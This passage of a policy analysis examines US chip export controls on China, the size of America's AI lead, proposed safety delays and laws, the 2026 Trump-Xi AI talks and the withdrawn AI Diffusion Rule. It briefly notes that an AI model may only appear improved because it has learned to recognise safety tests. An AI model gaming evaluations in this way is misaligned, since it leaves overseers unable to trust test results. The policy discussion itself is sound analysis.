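The six-week training delay is between a sixth and a third of a lead of four to eight months, which is similar to the quarter that Amodei suggested in 2025. But he was talking about the country's lead, and if OpenAI and Google keep training, the United States as a whole slows down much less than Anthropic does.

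Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thought the 14-day promise was hopelessly inadequate. He assumed that once AI was improving itself, reaching the dangerous level would take six more generations of Claude, a number he considered optimistic. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Amodei presented the promise as an experiment and a small first step.

Anthropic also has a reason to hold on to its lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's strategy as showing that responsible practices are possible and letting competition for staff and customers push other labs to copy them. Amodei says this works best for the company in front, but admits that being in front speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has at times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier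 Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes such sacrifices but says that at other times it does not. He considers its standards "woefully inadequate", which makes racing to spread them hard to justify.

Karpf objects to letting the leading company decide how fast everyone should go. A shared speed limit could protect the leader's position, so Anthropic's support for one is weaker evidence of sacrifice than slowing down alone would be.

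### China as an argument against safety laws

Opponents of safety laws still argue that these laws would let China win, although Amodei had expected a lead to weaken that objection. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how AI companies promoted the idea of a race. The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". When Amodei called for an AI slowdown in September 2026, Leavy's *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) made the same argument and praised Trump's posts about winning.

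A lead can even strengthen the objection to a safety delay, since a country that is ahead has something to lose. In May 2026 Anthropic argued in a paper on competition with China in 2028 that America's main task was to avoid squandering its advantage. Someone who accepts that could oppose a safety delay as well as chip sales. Mowshowitz replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China.

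Some states have passed AI laws. Amodei's June 2026 policy essay lists SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois, all of which Anthropic supported. These transparency laws mainly require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents, and they do not require labs to wait. At the end of November, Amodei was still proposing federal rules on testing and pace.

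### How much of the lead would safety rules cost?

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander estimated that the main safety demands would weaken the United States' position in the race by only 1 or 2 percent. The measures he looked at, SB 53, RAISE and a proposed federal bill, would mostly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether models can cause mass-casualty events and report the results.

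Alexander guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already do such tests, had budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work. That is a tenth of 1 percent of the cost of training a future model such as GPT-6, if training costs $25 billion, the low end of the estimate. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1 percent in total. He added perhaps another 1 percent for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he considered the next likely demands.

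If the United States can train a model ten times as large as China's best, diverting 2 percent of its training compute to safety would reduce that to about 9.8 times. With training compute growing fourfold a year, this would shorten the US lead by about five days.

Alexander considers what would happen if he were wrong by a factor of ten and there were ten such rules. One rule that raised costs by 10 percent would shorten the lead by about three and a half weeks. Ten would multiply costs by 2.6 and shorten the lead by more than eight months, which is as long as the whole lead on most tests. He says that no current proposal comes near this, and that people worried about the race should worry much more about chip sales. He also thinks safety rules might help the United States, for example by making companies protect their models from Chinese spies.

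His estimate is convincing for the laws he describes, but it covers only inexpensive measures. If those rules cause a five-day delay, the United States can adopt them with almost any lead and does not need chip controls to do so. The buffer argument is about precautions that take months. The cost of training is the wrong measure for those, because a lab that has to wait for an audit loses time even if the audit costs almost nothing. A month's wait shortens the lead by a month if it also delays work on the next model.

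Alexander accepts that much stricter rules could one day slow American AI substantially. He thinks the objection about China would become relevant if that happened in the 2030s, when he expects China to have solved its chip shortage. He adds that most people who want a complete pause want it to apply to China too.

### What could a few months buy?

Amodei argues in his September essay that extra time has become more valuable. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he saw little use for one, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn much more from current models about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

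If he is right, American labs lost little by not using their lead for safety in 2023, and the controls were useful mainly for preserving a lead until 2026. But most tests show a lead shorter than the year or two he now wants. This may be why he wants the American labs to slow down together and the government to seek an agreement with China.

There is very little evidence about how much risk a given delay removes. In his model, Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. He took the 40 percent from the AI Futures Project's guess about a system of government risk limits and applied it to a pause. With the same equations, a six-month pause would cut the risk to about 57 percent and a one-month pause to 72 percent, but both figures are simply scaled from the original guess.

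In the model, a month of safety research is also equally productive at every stage. If researchers learn more from stronger AI systems, as Amodei believes, the later months are more productive, but they are also harder to get. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the progress, which takes about three months at full speed, so a lab that waited for clear signs of danger before slowing down would have to act very quickly.

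Labs might also respond to better safety methods by taking more risk. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes more productive, competing labs speed up, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the improvement.

We can learn little from real delays, because nobody can see what would have happened without them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence on whether the safety measures that leading developers have voluntarily adopted work in the long term. Mythos is the easiest case to judge, because programmers can check that they have fixed a software flaw, and attackers who later get a stronger model cannot use that flaw. Alignment research has no equivalent check, because a model that seems to have improved may only have learned to recognise the tests.

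## Could the controls make AI more dangerous?

Some people who worry about AI accidents oppose the chip controls. They fear that refusing to sell China chips makes both countries rush to develop AI and ruins the chance of a joint slowdown. Most of the evidence for these fears is indirect. But even a modest harm could outweigh the controls' benefit, which may be small. Limiting Chinese companies to H20s probably added only a month or two to the American lead.

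### Do the controls make both sides hurry?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, argues in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* that American companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, while China's strategy puts long-term development first. Transformer quotes him calling the idea of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that might come true because people act on it.

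China's plans give this view some support. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, the government's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The latest five-year plan refers only cautiously to exploring ways to develop general AI, and Beijing has not pooled the country's chips into one large project. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, though they have much less money than their American competitors.

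The controls could push Beijing towards a race by showing that Washington thinks AI will decide which country dominates. The best example of this effect comes from American rhetoric rather than the chip controls themselves. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan called "Winning the AI Race", which, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, treats AI as a contest with a single victor. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, was at a conference in Shanghai at the time, where a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

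That same month, Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales. Opponents of the controls also talk about a race. Nvidia says America wins by sharing its technology, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as the world running on American technology. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competition in 2018, four years before the first chip rule. Dropping the controls would therefore probably not end talk of a race, but it would remove one of the actions that make such talk believable in Beijing.

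If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China, the United States also needs the controls less, because a country that isn't racing is less likely to overtake one that slows down. But whatever their government intended, Chinese companies have stayed four to eight months behind American developers, so some of them could still take the lead if the Americans stopped for a year.

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead does not make the leader safer if the rival's enmity grows in proportion. Nobody has measured how much enmity the controls have added.

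### Do they spoil the chance of a joint slowdown?

Trust between the United States and China matters most if AI that outperforms people at nearly everything is only a few years away. The safest course might then be for both countries to stop developing it until researchers know how to proceed. Each would have to believe that the other had stopped, and China has less reason to believe a government that is trying to hold it back.

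A large lead can also make an agreement harder to accept. The Chinese government teaches that technological weakness exposed the country to a century of foreign humiliation, so it is unlikely to agree to stay permanently behind. Any limit on AI capabilities would probably have to be the same for both countries. If they set it at the level of the best American models, American developers would have to wait while China caught up, so the United States would give up more by signing if the controls had lengthened its lead. The wait might be four to eight months at present, but it would be two years with the lead Amodei wanted.

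American arms control with the Soviet Union only partly supports this argument. The two countries first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet arsenal had roughly caught up. But in 1963, when the American arsenal was still several times larger, they and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Countries of unequal strength can give up a dangerous practice without settling who should be stronger. The United States and China could, for example, agree not to let AI systems improve themselves without human supervision.

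A country that is behind may also want an agreement more, because it expects to lose the race. If so, the controls make China more willing to negotiate, and Washington can offer to relax them as part of a deal.

### What did the 2026 talks produce?

President Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, while the United States was loosening some chip controls and tightening others. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that they discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing. Washington had already agreed to license some chips for China, but Stan reports that they were still not being shipped in September.

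Just before his second meeting with Xi, in Washington on 24 September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). At the meeting, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports.

Two days later, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The White House also announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which was to meet by November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would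 be serious enough for the channel, or what each country would tell the other.

On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the controls, including those on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish guardrails, but Trump told NBC News only that he and Xi thought it was good to have guardrails, at least at a minimal level. When the interviewer asked what that meant, Trump said they had not gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters. The two leaders may have shared an opinion, but Trump did not describe any rule they had agreed on. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that they took opposite positions on regulation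 in Shenzhen.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite the next day, saying both leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work. President Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly in November 2024, two years after the first chip rule, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

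China kept talking about AI safety while the controls were in force, even just after Washington had tightened them. This suggests that the controls do not make all cooperation impossible, but they may still have harmed it, because nobody knows what Xi would have offered without them. The leaders also had other reasons to meet. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they discussed farm exports, energy supplies and Iran's nuclear programme, and that earlier meetings had extended a trade truce.

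Trump and Xi did not try to negotiate a slowdown. A channel for reporting accidents requires much less trust than an agreement to stop training, which each country would want to verify inside the other's data centres. Trump also opposed global regulation, so relaxing the controls would not have been enough to get a slowdown in 2026. In September he gave America's lead over China as another reason not to hold AI back, according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

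The talks don't show that selling chips builds trust, either. The US was already allowing H200 sales when the May meeting ended without an AI agreement. But few of those chips had reached China, so the meeting was a poor test of what a real opening of the market would do.

### Do they cost the United States its leverage?

The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* says the controls have bought time but have also encouraged a Chinese technology industry independent of Western influence. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip that China's SMIC had made without the best Western machines. *Chip Export Controls Don't Work*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, uses this example to argue that controls give a temporary head start at best. Once China can make enough chips for itself, an American threat to withhold them will have little effect.

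A separate Chinese chip supply chain would also make an agreement to limit AI harder to check. Today inspectors could learn a lot about who has AI chips from a handful of suppliers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear-related goods that supplier countries control has between six and 59 manufacturers. Inspectors could not learn as much about chips from a Chinese supply chain unless Beijing let them into its factories.

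But China was already trying to make its own chips before October 2022, and Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* argues that the controls forced Chinese companies to use worse chips at a critical time. Selling American chips would not necessarily change Beijing's plans. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) points out that China can approve imports selectively, or make buyers take domestic chips as well. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips. He belonged to the administration that had allowed the sales, so he had some reason to play down how many chips China was getting, but the slow shipments fit his account.

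So the United States would probably lose much of this leverage eventually, with or without controls. Extra orders for Huawei may speed up that loss, but they can have little effect while Huawei is short of manufacturing capacity.

The objection about inspections is harder to answer, because the controls have already left gaps in the records inspectors would need. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, about a third of the AI compute in China arrived through smugglers. Lawful sales would have left invoices and delivery addresses. Inspectors could still look for large data centres, which use a lot of electricity, but they would have trouble proving they had found all the chips.

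### Do they make dangerous models cheaper?

A developer that cannot buy more chips has a strong reason to use its existing chips more efficiently. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London research institute Chatham House, attributes DeepSeek's progress to better memory management and synthetic data, which is training data generated by other models. If Chinese companies publish such methods, everyone can train a given model for less. That helps universities and small companies, but also groups that want to use AI to make a weapon.

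But DeepSeek also had good chips, and methods would have kept improving without the controls because American companies want lower costs too. Even a small acceleration could matter, though. Suppose a model that can help design a pathogen costs $1 billion to train, and the cost falls fourfold a year. After three years, it would cost about $16 million. If the controls made the cost fall fivefold a year instead, it would reach $16 million about five months earlier. Those five months would count against the controls for anyone who mainly wants to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. The fivefold rate is only an illustration, however, and nobody has shown that the controls made costs fall any faster.

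Efficiency also weakens any treaty that relies on counting chips, because a developer could train a dangerous model on fewer of them. Belfield acknowledges that large improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for proposals based on compute.

### Secrecy and Taiwan

A company that trained its model on smuggled chips has good reason not to explain how it did so, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how close a Chinese developer is to a dangerous capability. This secrecy could also make a pause harder to sustain, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

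Despite the controls, Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still release their models' weights, so anyone can test what the models can do. American companies keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons unrelated to the controls. The controls probably obscure how many chips Chinese companies have, and where they got them, more than what their released models can do.

One argument is that the controls might make a Chinese attack on Taiwan slightly more attractive. TSMC makes most of the world's best AI chips in Taiwan, which Beijing claims and has not ruled out taking by force. When Chinese companies could buy those chips freely, a war that destroyed TSMC's factories would have cut off both China and the United States. Under the controls, China would lose less from such a war, while the United States would lose just as much.

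Some critics add that Washington has usually reserved such broad technology restrictions for countries it treats as outcasts, such as Russia after its invasion of Ukraine. If China already faces one of the penalties for aggression, the threat of those penalties deters it less. But China still has far more to lose, including its trade with the United States. In November 2026 the two governments were discussing tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each other, only part of that trade. China's claim to Taiwan is also much older than the chip controls, and nobody outside its leadership knows how much chips affect its plans.

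The risk of war would probably grow if the controls worked very well. China has little reason to start a war over a four-to-eight-month gap that its companies may close. It might act differently if it believed the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage through AI that improves itself.

### Agreement first or lead first?

People who worry about AI accidents disagree about the controls partly because some hope for an international agreement and others expect to rely on a secure American lead. Those hoping for an agreement tend to oppose the controls, and the others tend to support them.

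Both groups can accept that competition with China discourages Washington from regulating its own companies. Amodei concluded that the United States needed a lead so that it could regulate without fear of losing. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) describes the opposite conclusion, that the United States must reach an agreement with China before it can control competition between American companies.

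Supporters of an agreement with China doubt that Washington would use a secure lead for safety. They think AI more capable than any human would probably go badly whichever country built it, so they see little value in America building it first. Some would accept chip restrictions, but only if the United States first offered China a shared set of rules and China refused. The United States would promise to lift the restrictions once China accepted. China would then know what it had to do to get the chips, which Biden's rules never specified.

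Those who want the United States to secure a lead before seeking a treaty reply that nobody is in a position to make the treaty come first. They argue that anyone deciding whether to support the controls has to consider what this government and the next are likely to do, and that waiting for a president who wants a treaty gives China time to buy chips. They think an agreement is unlikely and that selling chips without conditions would hardly make one more likely. Many also expect American developers to be more careful than Chinese ones, or American models to have better values.

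A simple calculation shows how much the answer depends on these guesses. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent with neither controls nor an agreement, 48 percent with controls alone, and 10 percent with an agreement, and that the chance of an agreement is 5 percent while the controls remain. The overall risk with the controls in place is then about 46 percent. Dropping them would reduce that risk only if it raised the chance of an agreement above about 10 percent. If the controls alone cut the risk to 40 percent instead of 48, dropping them would have to raise the chance of an agreement to almost 29 percent.

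These figures are invented, but they show why the size of the lead matters to the dispute. If the controls lengthen the lead by only a month or two, and companies use little of that time for safety, a small improvement in the chance of an agreement would be worth more than the extra time. People who think the controls will lengthen the lead much more once AI is doing most AI research can reasonably demand better evidence before giving up the controls.

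### Could the United States trade chips for safeguards?

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes using the controls to get an agreement. Each country would make its developers notify the government before very large training runs, protect their models from theft, report how large data centres use their chips, and share the results of safety tests. An International AI Agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would monitor whether countries followed these rules. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that followed them could import the most advanced chips.

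To enforce the agreement, auditors would use a registry in which every advanced chip had a unique number, and would check at random who had the chips. They could also send coded questions to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be in use for a training run that its owner had not reported. The auditors would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what for.

Belfield's rule would let China buy chips after inspectors had approved its safeguards, so the United States would not have to trust Beijing's promises. China might still find the offer unattractive, because it would have to admit inspectors while its competitors combined their efforts. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint project, and he leaves agreements with adversaries to the project's last phase.

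The United States would also take a risk, because China could dismiss the inspectors and keep the chips. Delivering the chips in instalments would limit the damage. By the lead formula, doubling China's training compute would shorten the US lead by six months, so Washington would need safeguards worth at least six months of lead in return.

Chatham House doubts that chips are useful for bargaining. It argues that smuggling and more efficient algorithms are weakening the chokepoint, and that success in AI increasingly depends on how quickly people adopt it. It also criticises Washington for changing policy so often that even allies cannot plan around it. It recommends combining limits on large training runs with checks on who rents computing time and restrictions on what people can ask AI models to do.

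These are good reasons not to rely on chip controls for decades, but weaker reasons not to use the controls in bargaining, since they are worth trading soon if they are losing value. The alternatives also depend partly on chips, because a government has to know where the computing power is to limit large training runs or check cloud customers.

Another objection is that governments should not trade away security measures at all. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, governments historically changed export controls when an adversary's behaviour, the technology or the threat changed, and did not use them as leverage in negotiations. Belfield's plan could meet that standard, because China would receive chips only after inspectors confirmed that its behaviour had changed. The Trump administration has allowed H200 sales with a 25 percent tariff, which raises money but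 does not require Chinese developers to make their models safer.

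## What was the AI Diffusion Rule, and why was it withdrawn?

Shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to attach conditions to chip sales, mostly for countries other than China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere and controlled the weights of the strongest closed models. The bureau released it on 13 January 2025 and gave exporters until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration issued a replacement eighteen months later.

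### Why officials wanted a worldwide rule

The 2023 controls had extended the licence requirement to countries through which chips might reach China, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes how slowly this worked. G42, an Emirati technology company, wanted Nvidia chips but had close ties to Chinese firms. After months of negotiation, it gave up its Chinese investments, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft, and Washington let it have the chips.

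Officials liked the result but could not negotiate this way with every company in every country. They also worried that Chinese developers were renting chips abroad or building data centres there through shell companies. They wanted standard terms under which large cloud companies and a few approved local ones would control who used the chips.

### Three groups of countries

The rule placed almost no restrictions on 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo were still effectively unable to buy AI chips, as before. All other countries were in a middle group, with limits on how much computing power each could import.

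A company's group depended on where its ultimate parent had its headquarters, as well as on where the chips were going. SemiAnalysis gives the example of Volvo, a Swedish carmaker that the rule would have treated as Chinese because Geely, a Chinese company, owns most of it.

Perkins Coie, a law firm, gives the quota for each country in the middle group as a total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the quota works out at

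790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s.

This quota was the total through 2027. The White House (2025) offered to double it for governments that aligned their policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. Small orders needed only a notification and did not count towards the quota.

The table converts the main limits into H100s. The last column shows how long one developer using all of those chips would take to train a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold for the rule's controls on model weights. The times are based on an assumed 400 trillion useful operations per second from each chip.

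| Limit for the middle group | TPP | H100s | Time to train the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small order without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,699 | 4.7 years |
| Country quota through 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 58 days |
| Country quota after an agreement with Washington | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 29 days |
| Approved local company, over two years | 5.1 billion | 320,000 | 9 days |

According to Carnegie, no model had reached the threshold in January 2025, so a country that put its whole quota into one cluster could have trained a model larger than any that existed. But the quota would have become more restrictive as models grew. If training compute grew fourfold a year, a model 16 times as large would be normal two years later, and the same chips would need two and a half years to train it.

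### Approved data-centre operators

A company from the middle group could apply to become what BIS calls a validated end user in a particular country, which would let it buy far more chips. It had to protect its data centres against intruders and hackers, and promise not to use the chips for abuses such as large-scale surveillance. Once approved, it could buy up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years, according to TechRepublic's *US Chip Export Rule Proposes Limits to Thwart Chinese GPUs*, and none of these counted towards the country's quota.

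Companies from the United States and its close allies could apply for a single approval covering most of the world. Carnegie says they had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, no more than a quarter outside the group of close allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one country of the middle group. An American cloud company with a million chips, for example, could put 70,000 of them in India, which is more than India's whole ordinary quota. The rule therefore gave the largest cloud companies a considerable advantage.

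### The first controls on model weights

Earlier rules had covered chips, memory and chipmaking machines. The AI Diffusion Rule also created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, about 30 times the compute DeepSeek used to train V3. Companies would need permission to send such weights to much of the world, and after a year they would have to meet security standards wherever they stored the weights abroad.

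The control did not cover models whose weights anyone can download. The threshold would also rise as developers released larger open models, since guarding a closed model's weights achieves little when a similar model is openly available.

The same classification let BIS restrict some chip rentals. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that BIS would presume that certain cloud services for Chinese customers would end in an unlicensed export of controlled weights. For example, if a Chinese developer rented chips in Malaysia to train a very large model, the finished weights would leave the data centre when the developer downloaded them.

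Amodei's argument for a lead fails if China can steal the best model or rent the chips to train its own. These provisions addressed both risks, but their protection against theft was limited because the security standards applied to weights that companies stored abroad, and American developers kept most of their strongest models in the United States.

### What the rule said about danger

In the introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited a US intelligence assessment to warn of military and intelligence uses of AI, weapons of mass destruction made by non-experts, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It had named the same four dangers in December 2024.

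But the AI Diffusion Rule said much more than earlier rules about the risk of non-experts making weapons, which is a safety reason for controls rather than a military one. It described how a model trained on chemical or biological data could give someone protocols and help them fix mistakes, so that they could make a weapon cheaply without special training. It also cited a Department of Homeland Security finding that AI could make such weapons easier to develop for groups as well as governments.

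The rule could have reduced this danger only slightly. A terrorist group that stole a model would need few chips to run it, and anyone could order 1,699 H100s without a licence. The group could also legally download an open model, so the weights control would have helped mainly while the strongest closed models were well ahead of the open ones.

BIS attributed all four dangers to "malicious actors" and did not list accidents or loss of control among them. The conditions for approved companies were also about security, requiring guards, cybersecurity and honest customers but no testing of how a model behaved.

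### Support from people worried about AI risk

The clearest safety argument for the rule came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. MIRI's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) supports the framework as a way to reduce catastrophic risk and discusses how it relates to a coordinated pause in dangerous AI development. A pause would be easier to enforce if most large data centres were in a few countries and their operators already reported to a government. MIRI also asked BIS to change how the definition of a controlled model depended on open models. It published the comment on 14 May, the day after BIS announced the withdrawal.

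Anthropic told BIS that American dominance in AI depended on a continued advantage in compute, and that the rule could extend the American lead by keeping China away from powerful AI infrastructure. In January, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, had praised the rule's approach in the *Wall Street Journal*. The House committee on competition with China had urged the Biden administration to go ahead with it. So the rule had support from both parties, and most of these supporters valued it mainly for helping to maintain the lead over China.

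The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, supported the rule's aims but wanted a simpler way to achieve them. Its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework* recommends steering compute towards allies, limiting imports by countries that fail to enforce American controls, and protecting important models stored abroad. It warns that an overly complicated rule could hinder lawful trade and cooperation with allies. To show why enforcement mattered, it cites reports that TSMC had made enough silicon for Huawei to build a million Ascend 910C chips despite the sanctions.

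### Objections from companies, allies and analysts

Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule. Carnegie quotes Oracle calling it "by far history's worst government technology idea". Both companies stood to lose sales, but they also argued that the rule would give China most of the world market, because countries in the middle group would turn to Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent to avoid American paperwork.

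Biden officials had considered this and found no evidence that China could export many AI chips soon. Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its own advanced chips, and Chinese companies were still smuggling in Nvidia chips. Later evidence mostly supports the officials, because Huawei was still short of manufacturing capacity in 2026. But a country planning data centres for the 2030s might reasonably have looked for a supplier that would not limit how many chips it could buy.

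Allied governments objected to their place in the ranking. Almost two dozen NATO members were in the middle group. According to TrendForce, a market research firm, that group also included India, Israel, Switzerland and Yemen. The ranking split the European Union, with Germany in the top group and Poland in the middle one. On the day the rule was released, two members of the European Commission said they were concerned and argued that letting the whole Union buy chips without limits was in America's own interest.

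Independent analysts were more divided. Carnegie thought the basic idea was sound, but that the text was long and full of compromises and would cause delays unless officials administered it well. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes how simple restrictions on China and a few other countries turned into a system for deciding who may import chips, how many, and where. TrendForce reports that CSIS also pointed out that the quotas would in effect shrink as chips improved. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so one country's quota would already have been only 0.25 percent of the total.

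The main weakness of the safety argument for the rule was that most of the burden fell on countries outside the AI race. Limiting chip sales to Poland lengthens the American lead over China only if some of those chips would otherwise have gone to Chinese developers. But it does limit how many countries can train frontier models, which matters to people who want few developers to have dangerous AI.

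### The withdrawal

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said the rule would hold back American innovation. BIS promised a much simpler replacement that would ensure American dominance in AI. Kharon, a sanctions and trade risk research company, quotes another reason, that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

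The reasons BIS gave for withdrawing the rule concerned innovation, paperwork and diplomacy, and were close to the objections from industry and allies. BIS did not argue that the rule was bad for safety or that its introduction exaggerated the dangers.

On the same day, BIS issued three guidance documents, listed in Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). One advised companies on preventing diversion. Another warned that anyone dealing in advanced chips from Chinese companies was probably breaking American law, because the makers had likely used American technology without a licence. The third, a policy statement, dealt with training AI models for customers in China and other embargoed countries. Freshfields, a law firm, says BIS had concluded that such training could help military intelligence or the development of weapons of mass destruction.

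The policy statement cautioned cloud companies but still allowed them to rent chips to Chinese developers if they had no reason to suspect a military purpose. National Law Review concluded that the withdrawal had apparently reopened the gap that the Biden rule was meant to close.

President Trump was in the Gulf that week. Nvidia announced that it would sell 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The United States and the Emirates announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build. The two governments had reportedly reached a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. Even if each chip were no better than an H100, one year's imports would be ten times the ordinary three-year quota under Biden's rule, though that rule would also have let approved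 operators exceed the quota.

The administration had gone back to bargaining country by country, which Biden's officials had found too slow. Both governments said the Emirates would protect American technology against diversion. The announcements otherwise dealt with investment and American influence and set no conditions for preventing accidents or loss of control. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued a rule that made exports to the Emirates easier.

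### Eighteen months without a replacement

BIS did not publish the formal rescission it had promised, so the AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, decided that BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the rule was itself a rule, and that BIS should have sent it to Congress. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that the GAO could not make BIS enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but the GAO's decision added to the confusion.

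Companies were also unsure whether sellers still needed a licence to supply businesses headquartered in China, wherever those businesses operated. The requirement dated from 2023, but the AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten that part of the regulations. BIS issued guidance at the end of May 2026 saying that the requirement still applied. A draft replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule also circulated that year. Tom's Hardware reports that the Commerce Department denied it was bringing the Biden-era rule back.

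Meanwhile, companies kept sending restricted chips to data centres in Southeast Asia that served Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's middle estimate is that Chinese companies rented 1.03 million H100-equivalents of compute abroad, about 20 times the rule's ordinary quota for one country. Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, nearly three times that quota.

The lead formula gives a rough estimate that rented chips shorten the American lead by about four months, though the real effect is probably two months or less. If the rule had not been withdrawn and had stopped all the renting, the lead might have been up to two months longer.

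The withdrawal's real effect was probably smaller. Some of the chips were already abroad before May 2025, and under the rule, approved cloud companies could still have served Chinese customers whose models were below the threshold. Chinese companies that could not rent chips might also have smuggled more of them. Even so, the withdrawal may have reduced the US lead about as much as letting China buy H100s instead of H20s would have.

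### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds and replaces the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS filed it for public inspection on 16 November 2026, and it took effect when the *Federal Register* published it on 19 November. It sets no worldwide quotas and focuses on rented access to chips and on five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

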